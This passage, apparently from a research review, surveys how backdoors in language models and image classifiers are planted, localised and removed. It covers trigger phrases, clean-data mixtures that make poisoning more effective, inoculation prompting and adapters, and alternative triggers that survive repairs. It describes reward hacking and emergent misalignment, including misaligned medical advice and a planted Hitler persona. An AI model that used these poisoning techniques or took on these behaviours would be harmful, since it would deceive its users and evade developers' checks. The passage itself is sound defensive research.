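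The repair may also have side effects, because the defender has to replace the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect approximation. With no features removed, the approximation alone reduced the French trigger's success rate to 82%, from the 99% that Kulumba and colleagues measured in the unaltered model. The share of French outputs also does not show whether the model still writes good English or translates well on request.

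The capital-city backdoor may have the same structure, but this is a guess from the Gaperon results, since nobody has traced that backdoor through the model. Some part of the model has to respond to "Quartz ledger:", and that part would have little other use. The backdoor also relies on repeating the user's claim, which the model has to do when a user asks about the capital of Peru in their novel. Disabling the response to the phrase might therefore leave other capabilities intact, while disabling the repetition could also stop the model from answering within a fictional premise.

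### Whether few means exclusive

Other researchers have found that a few components account for much of a backdoor's effect, which can look like evidence that the backdoor has separate machinery. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attribution* that disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads reduces attack success by over 90%.

The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model label world news as sport, another made it refuse every request, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. To rank the attention heads, they averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, patched this average into prompts without the trigger, and measured how much more probable the attacker's response became. They then disabled the 32 highest-ranked heads.

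A second experiment summed the average outputs of those 32 heads and subtracted the resulting vector from the model's activations at a single layer. The table gives attack success in percent, with the vector subtracted at whichever layer worked best.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Before | 32 heads disabled | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mislabelling news | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
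| Llama-2-7B | Refusing every request | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Complying with harmful requests | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mislabelling news | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusing every request | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Complying with harmful requests | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

Disabling the heads cut attack success by more than 90% in only two of the six cases, both on Llama-2, and it barely affected the refusal backdoor on Qwen2.5. The vector reduced attack success much more in most cases, while vectors built from random heads had little effect, so the ranking does identify heads that matter to the backdoor.

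The ranking measures how strongly each head promotes the attacker's response, so it does not single out heads that matter only to the backdoor. The heads behind the refusal backdoor, for example, might also produce the model's legitimate refusals. The vector also includes whatever the selected heads contribute to every answer, because Yu and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over triggered prompts without subtracting their average over clean ones.

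One could check whether the heads serve only the backdoor by ranking heads for the skill in the same way and comparing the lists, as Lasnier and colleagues did for languages. One could also test the skill after removing the backdoor heads. The news models would have suited this second check, because they learned to classify news in the same fine-tuning run as the backdoor, but Yu and colleagues do not report how well the models classified ordinary news after the heads were removed.

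The number of components involved also depends on the method. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, disabling the single top-ranked head never lowered attack success by more than 15 points. Lin, Yu and colleagues, in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), instead forced single heads in critical layers to attend equally to every position, which reduced attack success by 38–60%, depending on the trigger.

A localisation experiment can mislead if it measures only the planted behaviour, because damaging the model can also remove that behaviour. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied small GPT-2-type models in which a trigger led to toxic text. In three-layer toy models, they replaced each component's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. Doing this to any one of the three MLPs eliminated the negative output, and from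 this and other tests they concluded that the MLPs in early layers matter most to the backdoor. But doing the same to the first layer's attention heads also eliminated the negative output, because the model could no longer produce coherent text.

Lamparth and Reuel also froze the MLPs during the poisoned training, so only the other parts of the model could change. The models still learned a weaker version of the backdoor, though it took 50% longer. A backdoor may therefore occupy certain components because they are the easiest to adapt, and a different training run could put it elsewhere.

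### Removing one backdoor at a time

If backdoors share machinery with each other, removing one should damage others, as Bouger and colleagues found with German and French output. The eight backdoors they studied, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, form four pairs:

- continuing in French or in German,
- describing a positive or a negative situation,
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE",
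- writing entirely in upper or in lower case.

Each trigger consists of three uncommon words. Each removal took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens of web text, with the trigger in 1% of the samples.

Removing one backdoor also suppressed others, both within the same pair and across pairs, whereas training on ordinary text did not. On the 8B Llama model, most of these effects ran in both directions, so removing a language backdoor also suppressed the case backdoors. In Gaperon-8B, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the two language backdoors, even though the model had learned those in pre-training and the lower-case one much later.

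To explain which backdoors fall together, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance, or activation-shift distance for short. It compares two removals by how much each changes every attention head and MLP in the model. Take a backdoor b, and let d_ℓ(b) be the average change in the output of component ℓ on prompts with b's trigger after the researchers have removed b itself. The change is usually measured by cosine distance. Let d_ℓ(b′) be the average change on the same prompts after they have removed a different backdoor, b′. The activation-shift distance is

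D(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ | d_ℓ(b′) − d_ℓ(b) |.

In an invented model with three components, suppose removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on prompts with the French trigger, its distance from the French removal is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing the "Bob" backdoor changes them by 0, 0 and 0.1, its distance is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. One would then expect removing the German backdoor to harm the French backdoor more than removing the "Bob" backdoor does.

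Bouger and colleagues found this by comparing the distance with the remaining attack success at every step of every removal. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.929 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.721 on Gaperon-8B. Attack success tended to stay high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

These correlations describe the pattern well but reveal less about its cause. Once a model stops writing French after a trigger, the activations of its later layers will look more like those for English, whichever training caused the change. A small distance may therefore partly result from the backdoor's disappearance. The measure also records how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still count as identical. Finally, the data points include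 successive steps of the same training run, which are not independent.

### Shared machinery or a learned habit

These results could mean that the backdoors share some of their machinery, so that changing it for one changes it for others, or that the removal training teaches the model a general habit of ignoring strings of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues concede that such a habit could account for part of the effect, since all eight triggers have the same form. The comparison with ordinary text does not rule this out, because that text contained no such strings and so could not have taught the habit.

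The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds, which is evidence that habit is not the whole explanation. Their triggers are also three rare words, so a model that had simply learned to ignore such strings would have lost these two backdoors as well. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing language or case.

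They also tried a different kind of trigger, replacing the three words that triggered positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Training the model to ignore the owls noticeably weakened the French backdoor, and a habit about rare words would not explain that. Training it to ignore the French trigger had little effect on the owl backdoor. These results are weak evidence because the pair was a poor choice for this test: the French and positive-sentiment backdoors had affected each other only weakly even before the trigger was changed.

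Backdoors with more varied triggers provide better evidence for shared machinery. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by, among other things, a date, a password, and the country a user mentions. They ran triggered prompts through a backdoored Qwen model and its clean original, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features whose activity differed most between the two models. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors.

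The researchers then suppressed these features in models with other backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that reverses the sentiment of reviews, by 79% for one that gives unsafe advice, and by 44% for one that refuses requests. But this sharing of features had limits, since suppressing a single feature never reduced the sentiment backdoor's success by more than 42% when the attacker had planted it by editing the weights directly.

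These triggers differ too much in form for a habit of ignoring rare words to be responsible. But a backdoored model also differs from its original in every other way the fine-tune changed it, so some of the shared features may reflect fine-tuning in general. Suppressing a feature the model needs to follow instructions could also lower attack success.

The Gaperon studies also found overlap between backdoors. Lasnier and colleagues found that the French and German triggers shared three of their ten strongest heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. Antoun and colleagues found trigger features common to both languages in 13 of the 8B model's 27 layers, but in none of the 1B model's layers. Lin and colleagues report that when they planted new backdoors in a model that already had some, the new and old ones clustered together in its representations. Some sharing between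 backdoors is therefore likely, though a tendency to ignore odd strings may well have strengthened the transfer that Bouger and colleagues saw.

### What each reading means for skills

If the model has learned to ignore strings of rare words, the machinery behind the planted behaviour is probably still there. This would help preserve skills such as French, because the heads that produce it would be untouched. But the model would do worse on prompts in which unusual words matter, such as a question about three obscure plants. Ignoring rare words also would not protect against other kinds of trigger, such as a date.

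If the backdoors share machinery, the effect of removing it depends on what else it does. Removing machinery that only detects triggers, like some of the features Antoun and colleagues found, could disable the backdoors without harming other capabilities. But if the shared parts are the heads that normally set the output language, removing a German backdoor could impair the model's German, and perhaps its ability to change style or format on request.

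The steady benchmark scores that Bouger and colleagues report would probably not reveal such damage. Their three benchmarks cover general knowledge, school science and common sense in English, and none requires the model to write German or use capital letters, the abilities most closely related to the planted behaviours. One could test whether removing the backdoor had damaged a model's German by having each repaired model translate a few hundred sentences into French and German and comparing the results with the control's.

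## How the training mixture decides what the behaviour attaches to

Whether a planted behaviour attaches to its trigger depends on the other examples in the training set. Suppose every example in the capital-city case began with "Quartz ledger:" and every target answer repeated the user's guess. The model could fit this data equally well by repeating the guess when the phrase appears or by repeating it whenever someone asks about a capital. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these two rules, so the outcome would depend on which one is easier for the model to learn.

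Khilar's training set did not have this ambiguity, because seven in eight of its examples lacked the phrase and gave the correct capital. These contrast examples use the same task as the poisoned ones but have neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding contrast examples can turn poisoned data that otherwise has almost no effect into a working backdoor.

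### Clean examples that complete a backdoor

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so no training example contained a German word. The habit of answering in German could still pass to a copy of the same model through subliminal learning.

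They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions. It never answered in German, even when the user was Michael. Next they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

The extra training steps that came with the larger mixture do not explain the result. A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps gave no German answers, and students trained on 100,000 poisoned lists gave them at most 4% of the time. When the researchers held the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate of German answers was zero at both ends of the range and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at that share, so the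 height of the peak is uncertain.

Three other experiments did not depend on hidden signals from a teacher. One used American bird names from the 1830s. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names can make it answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Clarke and colleagues put "Michael" before requests answered with outdated names, and other users' names before requests answered with current ones.

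Another experiment used reward hacking, or gaming the stated measure of success. In one example, the user will score a definition by its share of technical keywords, so the assistant replies with little more than a list of keywords. The trigger was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The researchers then tested for emergent misalignment, the spread of a narrow bad habit into broad misbehaviour. They measured whether the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for example by telling a worried relative that a swallowed button battery is harmless.

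The last experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with a white patch in the corner as the trigger. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that produced each behaviour.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Trigger, poison only | Trigger, clean examples added | No trigger, clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0 | 72.0 | 0 |
| Bird names | Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1 | 71.9 | up to 6.1 |
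| Reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| Digits | Reads 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 | up to 0.3 |

The bird-name figures are probably too high. A language model judged the answers, and a human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of a sample of the answers the model had counted. The reward-hacking effect is small, and Clarke and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint, which may add about a point. But every training set in that experiment had 970 examples, so the student with the higher rate had seen only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the other.

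In the digit experiment, the poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4, with the patch and the label "7". The training set also contained ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, but no unpatched digits from 0 to 4 for contrast. After this training, the network read 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, so it had attached the behaviour to the digits. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch broke that link, and the patch then changed the network's answer even on digits that had not been poisoned. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s had no such effect, and the attack succeeded on only 6.2% of those digits.

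Clean data therefore has to resemble the poisoned task. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data reduced the rate of German answers to zero. In the reward-hacking experiment, the rate under the trigger was 15.7% with clean answers to the same kind of task, 9.7% with general instruction data and 6.0% with school mathematics problems. The behaviour also depended on the trigger being in the training data. When the researchers deleted the names from every example, students gave no German answers in any of nine settings.

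### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, ordinary regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose the poisoned examples contain an amount θ of the planted trait. The student can fit this amount with a contribution t from the task, a contribution g from the trigger, or both. The n_p poisoned examples have both the task and the trigger, while the n_c clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. A number q between 0 and 1 measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one.

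Leaving out random noise, training then minimises

n_p(θ − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g².

The first term is the error on poisoned examples. The second is the error on clean ones, where any contribution from the task is a mistake. The last two are the penalties that keep the student close to the original model. They have the same effect as adding *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the trigger alone, all without the trait.

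Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The task shapes the whole prompt and the format of the reply, whereas the trigger is one name. Because the task feature is so large, a small coefficient on it is enough to produce the trait, and the penalty on small coefficients is low.

Write r for the part of the trait that remains unexplained, so r = θ − t − g. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives

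(a + q·n_c)·t = c·g = n_p·r.

The trait therefore divides among the task, the trigger and the unexplained remainder in the proportions 1/(a + q·n_c), 1/c and 1/n_p. The trigger's share is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Adding clean examples increases the penalty for attributing the trait to the task but doesn't change the penalty for attributing it to the trigger. The table shows how the trait is divided between the two for 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean ones (q = 1), with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

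| Clean examples | Task | Trigger (L) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% | 23% |

Without clean examples, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples, it is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the student trained without clean examples shows almost none of the trait, while the student trained with 100,000 shows most of it.

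The formula also matches the ablations. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and leaves L at 0.03. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so a handful of poisoned examples is never enough for a high L.

Activations in two students support the account. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved each student's activations, near the end of the network, in the direction associated with answering in German. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to change the language of its answers. In a student trained on a mixture, it was 600 units for Michael, while the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. For comparison, an explicit instruction to answer in German moved the original model's activations by 736 units.

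### Results that the regression does not explain

With these constants, the formula keeps L near 0.03 when all the data is poisoned, regardless of the amount. Yet Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model that Clarke and colleagues tested, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The formula also implies that adding examples of both kinds should strengthen the effect. But in an experiment with number lists from a misaligned teacher, the student gave misaligned answers 70% of the time after training on about 5,000 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists, and only 26% of the time after training on 150,000 of each.

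The regression also leaves out two parts of the training procedure, batches and the optimiser. Models learn from small batches of examples. With 500 poisoned lists, once the average batch held fewer than one of them, the rate fell as clean data increased. Plain gradient descent, which lacks the adaptive step sizes of the usual optimiser, produced no German answers.

The position of the peak is another difficulty. For a training set of fixed size, the formula puts the highest rate at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), which is one half if the clean task matches perfectly. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would imply a q of only about 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for number prompts that differ mainly in the user's name. Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

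### A more reliable backdoor that is easier to separate

Clarke and colleagues do not test what the regression implies for removal. Without clean examples, a defender who found and deleted everything the trigger contributes would remove only 3% of the trait. Another 96% would remain attached to the task, and the defender could not remove it without changing how the model does the task. With 100,000 contrast examples, the same deletion would remove nearly everything the student learned about the trait and nothing the task needs. Contrast examples may therefore make a backdoor both more reliable and easier to tell apart from the skill.

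The measurements inside the two students fit this inference, which would make the backdoor direction (the average difference between activations with and without the trigger) large and distinctive in the student trained on the mixture and faint in the other. The inference might also help explain why Khilar's narrow edit removed most of the capital-city backdoors with few side effects, since those models had seven contrast examples for each poisoned one. But it concerns only the link between trigger and behaviour, not the mechanisms that the behaviour shares with ordinary skills, and a defender would still have to find the trigger.

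Contrast also makes poisoned data harder to audit. A developer who trained a test model on the suspicious reward-hacking examples alone would have found that 6.7% of its answers under the trigger were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The developer might then have judged the examples nearly harmless.

Some harmful training data causes broad misbehaviour when used alone, and adding clean data then confines the behaviour to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then trained other copies with a fixed instruction before each bad example and mixed in 30,000 ordinary examples. Those copies gave misaligned answers about half the time with the instruction and 3% to 5% of the time without it, which is about the model's rate before fine-tuning.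 The instruction came from a defence that deliberately uses this effect.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, then fine-tunes as usual. The instruction explains the behaviour during training but is absent when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed the method at the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

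Tan and colleagues illustrate the method by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the fine-tuned model answered general questions in English but still often used capitals. The instruction made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to use capitals, but did not have this effect on a smaller Qwen model.

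The proposed mechanism is that the instruction leaves less to learn. Suppose the model would give a Spanish answer a probability of 1% by default and 90% when told to speak Spanish. The instruction then reduces the loss on that answer from −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to −log 0.9, or about 0.1. With so little loss left, training does little to shift the weights towards Spanish. The instruction doesn't remove the loss from missing capitals, so the model still learns to use them.

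Tan and colleagues also tested the method on a planted backdoor. Their training set had 6,000 examples of insecure code, marked by an odd string of characters in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Ordinary training produced a model that gave misaligned answers whenever the string appeared. The researchers then trained with an instruction describing an assistant that is malicious only if the prompt contains an unusual token. When they removed the instruction after training, the trigger had largely stopped working. The instruction didn't name the string or identify the poisoned examples. A version that mentioned only "an unusual behaviour" also worked, but instructions that described the malice without the condition were much less effective.

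Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a shared fine-tune, and its method requires unusually little of the defender. In the capital-city case, a developer might add one sentence about unusual phrases to every example without having found the trigger "Quartz ledger:". But the developer must control the training run, so the method cannot repair a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. The experiment also measured misaligned answers rather than how much the model learned from the secure code, so it is unclear whether the method reduced that learning.

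### Effects on skills

Wichers and colleagues looked more closely at skills, and one of their four settings resembles the capital-city case. They trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user proposes a correct solution and the assistant praises it before working through the problem. The model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Most of the instructions they tested for telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this habit, but also slightly lowered accuracy on the problems. The wording made a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

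In a coding setting, every training example was a program written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions tested, a Qwen model still wrote more correct programs than before training, presumably because it could learn syntax and the answer format from the bad programs. In a third setting, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores in training. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern. In the fourth, the training data were toxic but persuasive replies from an online forum. Four of five instructions made the model's replies less toxic and slightly more persuasive.

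A developer who is unsure whether a dataset is poisoned may want to inoculate anyway, so Wichers and colleagues applied the method to clean data. They found no significant loss in performance on the tasks themselves, though a model trained on the forum replies became worse at following instructions in general. They also found that instructions tend to work better when they strongly elicit the behaviour from the untrained model (correlations between 0.57 and 0.90), so the method is weak when the model refuses or cannot perform the behaviour.

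These experiments are reasonable evidence that inoculation preserves much of a new skill, but they concern habits that appear on ordinary inputs, and none includes a planted trigger.

### When the instruction becomes the trigger

If an instruction accompanies every bad example, the behaviour can attach to that instruction. The model may then still learn the behaviour and show it whenever something like the instruction appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this often happens.

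Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without a system prompt, the model appeared well behaved. But harmless system prompts, such as one describing it as a truth-seeking AI, led it to give misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

A second experiment used an existing backdoor. Its training set mixed 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on it called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when the format was present. As a defence, Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs when the instruction was absent at test time, but when the format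 and the instruction were both present, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also revived the persona.

With one loosely related prompt, though, some models never showed the persona and others showed it in 90% of answers. A different instruction, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back.

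Mixing bad data with good can have the same result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another mixture, 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned under normal conditions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Nobody had designed a trigger in either case. As in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, the good examples taught the model where not to show the behaviour.

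These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding, reported by Dubiński and colleagues, that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the reinforcement learning it uses for its own models. Part of the difference may be due to whether the model wrote the training text itself. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own inoculated answers, harmless or opposite instructions had no effect, and restoring the inoculation instruction made 11.6% of its answers misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers with their written reasoning included, the rate under the restored instruction was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier test without reasoning. But the less favourable results are more relevant to a developer who fine-tunes on outside data, as in a typical shared fine-tune, because the model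 did not write that text and it may contain no reasoning.

Several groups have tried to keep the benefit without the new trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction to only some of the examples and gives the others neutral prompts. On average over six setups, this preserved more of the wanted trait and let less of the unwanted one leak into ordinary use. There were exceptions, including one setup where a single neutral prompt increased the leakage. The examples with neutral prompts may narrow what triggers the behaviour by providing a contrast to the instruction. If the regression is right, they could also make the exact instruction a stronger trigger.

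Another approach makes the instruction hard to reproduce. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces it with a specially trained token. After inoculation, typing the instruction brought back misalignment in 12% to 32% of answers if it was an ordinary phrase, and in at most 8% if it was the trained token. However, one of the three models showed the wanted trait less often with the token, in 15% to 49% of answers instead of about 50%. Concealing the token may not be enough, because a model can associate it with ordinary words. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which also uses a learned token, prompts that mentioned a quarantine raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51.

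Developers could at least test for such triggers more systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to revive a suppressed behaviour produce activations similar to those the original instruction produces. This similarity was a better predictor of a prompt's strength as a trigger than similarity between the texts.

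### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a removable part of the model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers can train, attach and detach while the original weights stay fixed. The method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted behaviour. These can come from a different source than the main training data.
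2. Attach this adapter, freeze it, and train a second adapter on data that shows both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

If W is the original weights, U the first adapter and T the second, the model has weights W + U + T during the main training and W + T in use. The last step subtracts U, much as task arithmetic subtracts a task vector, except that U was already in place while T was being trained. Because U already produced the unwanted behaviour, training put less pressure on T to produce it.

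In one test, the researchers wanted a Qwen model to learn to answer in French from a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 general conversations rewritten to be badly misaligned, then trained the second on the French sports advice. With the first adapter removed, the model answered in French about as often as a model trained with inoculation prompting, and it was less misaligned.

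Riché and colleagues repeated this in nine setups with five model families. Their retention measure is like the share of skill gain kept, but it uses a model trained on clean data instead of the backdoored one and has a maximum of 1. The basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted behaviour but, by this measure, kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

Two variants add a gate, a small trained function that sets how strongly the first adapter is applied at each word. The simpler gate improved retention. The other also turns the second adapter down whenever it turns the first one up, and its retention was similar to ordinary training on the mixed data. Suppression weakened as retention improved. The confidence intervals for these averages are wide, so the ranking of the methods is tentative. Most of the wanted traits were habits of style, such as adding academic references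 or inserting advertisements, which may be easier to preserve than a difficult skill.

The content of the first adapter matters. A random adapter of the same size made almost no difference, and one trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted behaviour much less. Adapters can also suppress behaviour that no instruction elicits. In one setup, the model was trained on French answers written in a cipher that the original model could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher, while all three adapter methods let it learn French without reliably learning the cipher.

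Riché and colleagues looked for accidental triggers in three setups where inoculation prompting had created them. They tested each model with system prompts that negated the instruction, copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. They found no new triggers for the basic adapter, weak ones in one setup for the simpler gate, and clear ones in two setups for the other gate. All of these were weaker than the triggers left by inoculation prompting. An automated auditor searched for harmful responses in two of the setups and found none beyond those of the original model in models with the basic adapter or the simpler gate. Direct requests still produced the unwanted behaviour after every method.

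None of the nine setups contained a deliberately planted trigger, and the basic adapter may not suit one that does. In the capital-city case, a first adapter that always repeats the user's guess would be wrong on seven examples in eight. The second adapter, which stays in use, would have to learn to cancel this behaviour except when "Quartz ledger:" appears, so it would still depend on the phrase. Tan and colleagues' instructions that described malice without a condition may have failed for a similar reason. A gate that learns to apply the first adapter only after the phrase could avoid the problem, because the developer discards the gate along with that adapter.

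## Whether silencing the known trigger removes the behaviour

Someone who receives a finished model cannot use inoculation, so they usually repair the model and then run the original trigger again. They count the repair as a success if the planted behaviour no longer appears. But a model can pass this test and still show the behaviour on some other input, or respond to the trigger with a new mistake.

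### Other inputs that produce the attacker's label

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, repaired backdoored image classifiers and then searched for "alternative triggers", other small changes to an image that produce the attacker's label. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, after each of two defences. BAN fine-tunes the model on clean images while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean teacher model. The figures are the percentage of images given the attacker's label, which would be about 10% by chance.

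| Trigger | Original trigger, after BAN | Search, after BAN | Original trigger, after NAD | Search, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Overlay | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Different for each image | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Their explanation is that many inputs map to the same region of the model's feature space. The network compresses the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features and computes its answer from those, so very different images can have nearly the same features. Suppose a model computes a single feature, h = x₁ + x₂, and gives the attacker's label whenever h exceeds 5. A trigger that adds 6 to x₁ will usually work, but so will adding 6 to x₂ or 3 to each. A repair that makes the model ignore x₁ disables the original trigger, but adding 6 to x₂ still works as well as before.

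Shifting the features of 100 clean images along the backdoor direction raised the average probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. This is good evidence that the direction influences the answer in that model before any repair.

The claim about the region is harder to assess, because Abad and colleagues define it as all the features that the last layer assigns to the attacker's label. Every classifier has such a region for every label, containing the features of genuine members of the class, so many inputs lead there in a clean model too. The alternative triggers are evidence of a surviving backdoor only if they are easier to find in a repaired model than in a clean one, or if they work through something that only a backdoored model has.

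### The same search on clean models

Images with small optimised changes, called adversarial examples, can also fool classifiers that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested such clean classifiers with the original triggers, which had almost no effect, but did not run their search on those classifiers. Their results therefore show that the repaired classifiers are easy to fool into giving the attacker's label, but not that the backdoor is the reason.

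They tried to rule out ordinary adversarial examples by rewarding the search for moving an image's features along the backdoor direction. However, they measured these features just before the last layer, where any image the model mistakes for the attacker's class has probably moved in much the same direction. A search without this reward also worked well on the unrepaired CIFAR-10 models, reaching 98% for the patch while changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

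Raising the limit on the permitted change from 8 levels to 32 raised the plain search's success rate from 22% to 94% for the trigger that differs for each image. Abad and colleagues give 32 levels as the limit for their main results and 8 as their default elsewhere. They do not specify which limit they used on the repaired models, and a control would have to use the same one.

An earlier study did include clean models. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for a single small change, of at most about 13 brightness levels, that would restore the attacker's label when added to every triggered image. The table shows how often the search succeeded, averaged over several attacks and defences.

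| Network and dataset | Never backdoored (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |

The search succeeded more often on repaired models than on clean ones in all four settings, by 18 points on average, so the repairs probably left part of the backdoor in place. But it also succeeded on 62% of images in clean models, so most of its success does not depend on a backdoor.

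On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the setting closest to Abad and colleagues' table, the gap between repaired and clean models is only nine percentage points, partly because some repairs had failed. One of the six defences left the original trigger working for four of the seven attacks. Four defences reduced average attack success to below 7%. On the models repaired by those four, the search succeeded 92% of the time, seven points more than on clean models.

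A classifier with no backdoor might have given rates similar to the 63% to 87% in the newer study. That study's search can tailor a separate change to each image, which gives it more freedom than a search for one change that works on all of them, and the more restricted search reached 85% on clean models. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models differently and started from different images.

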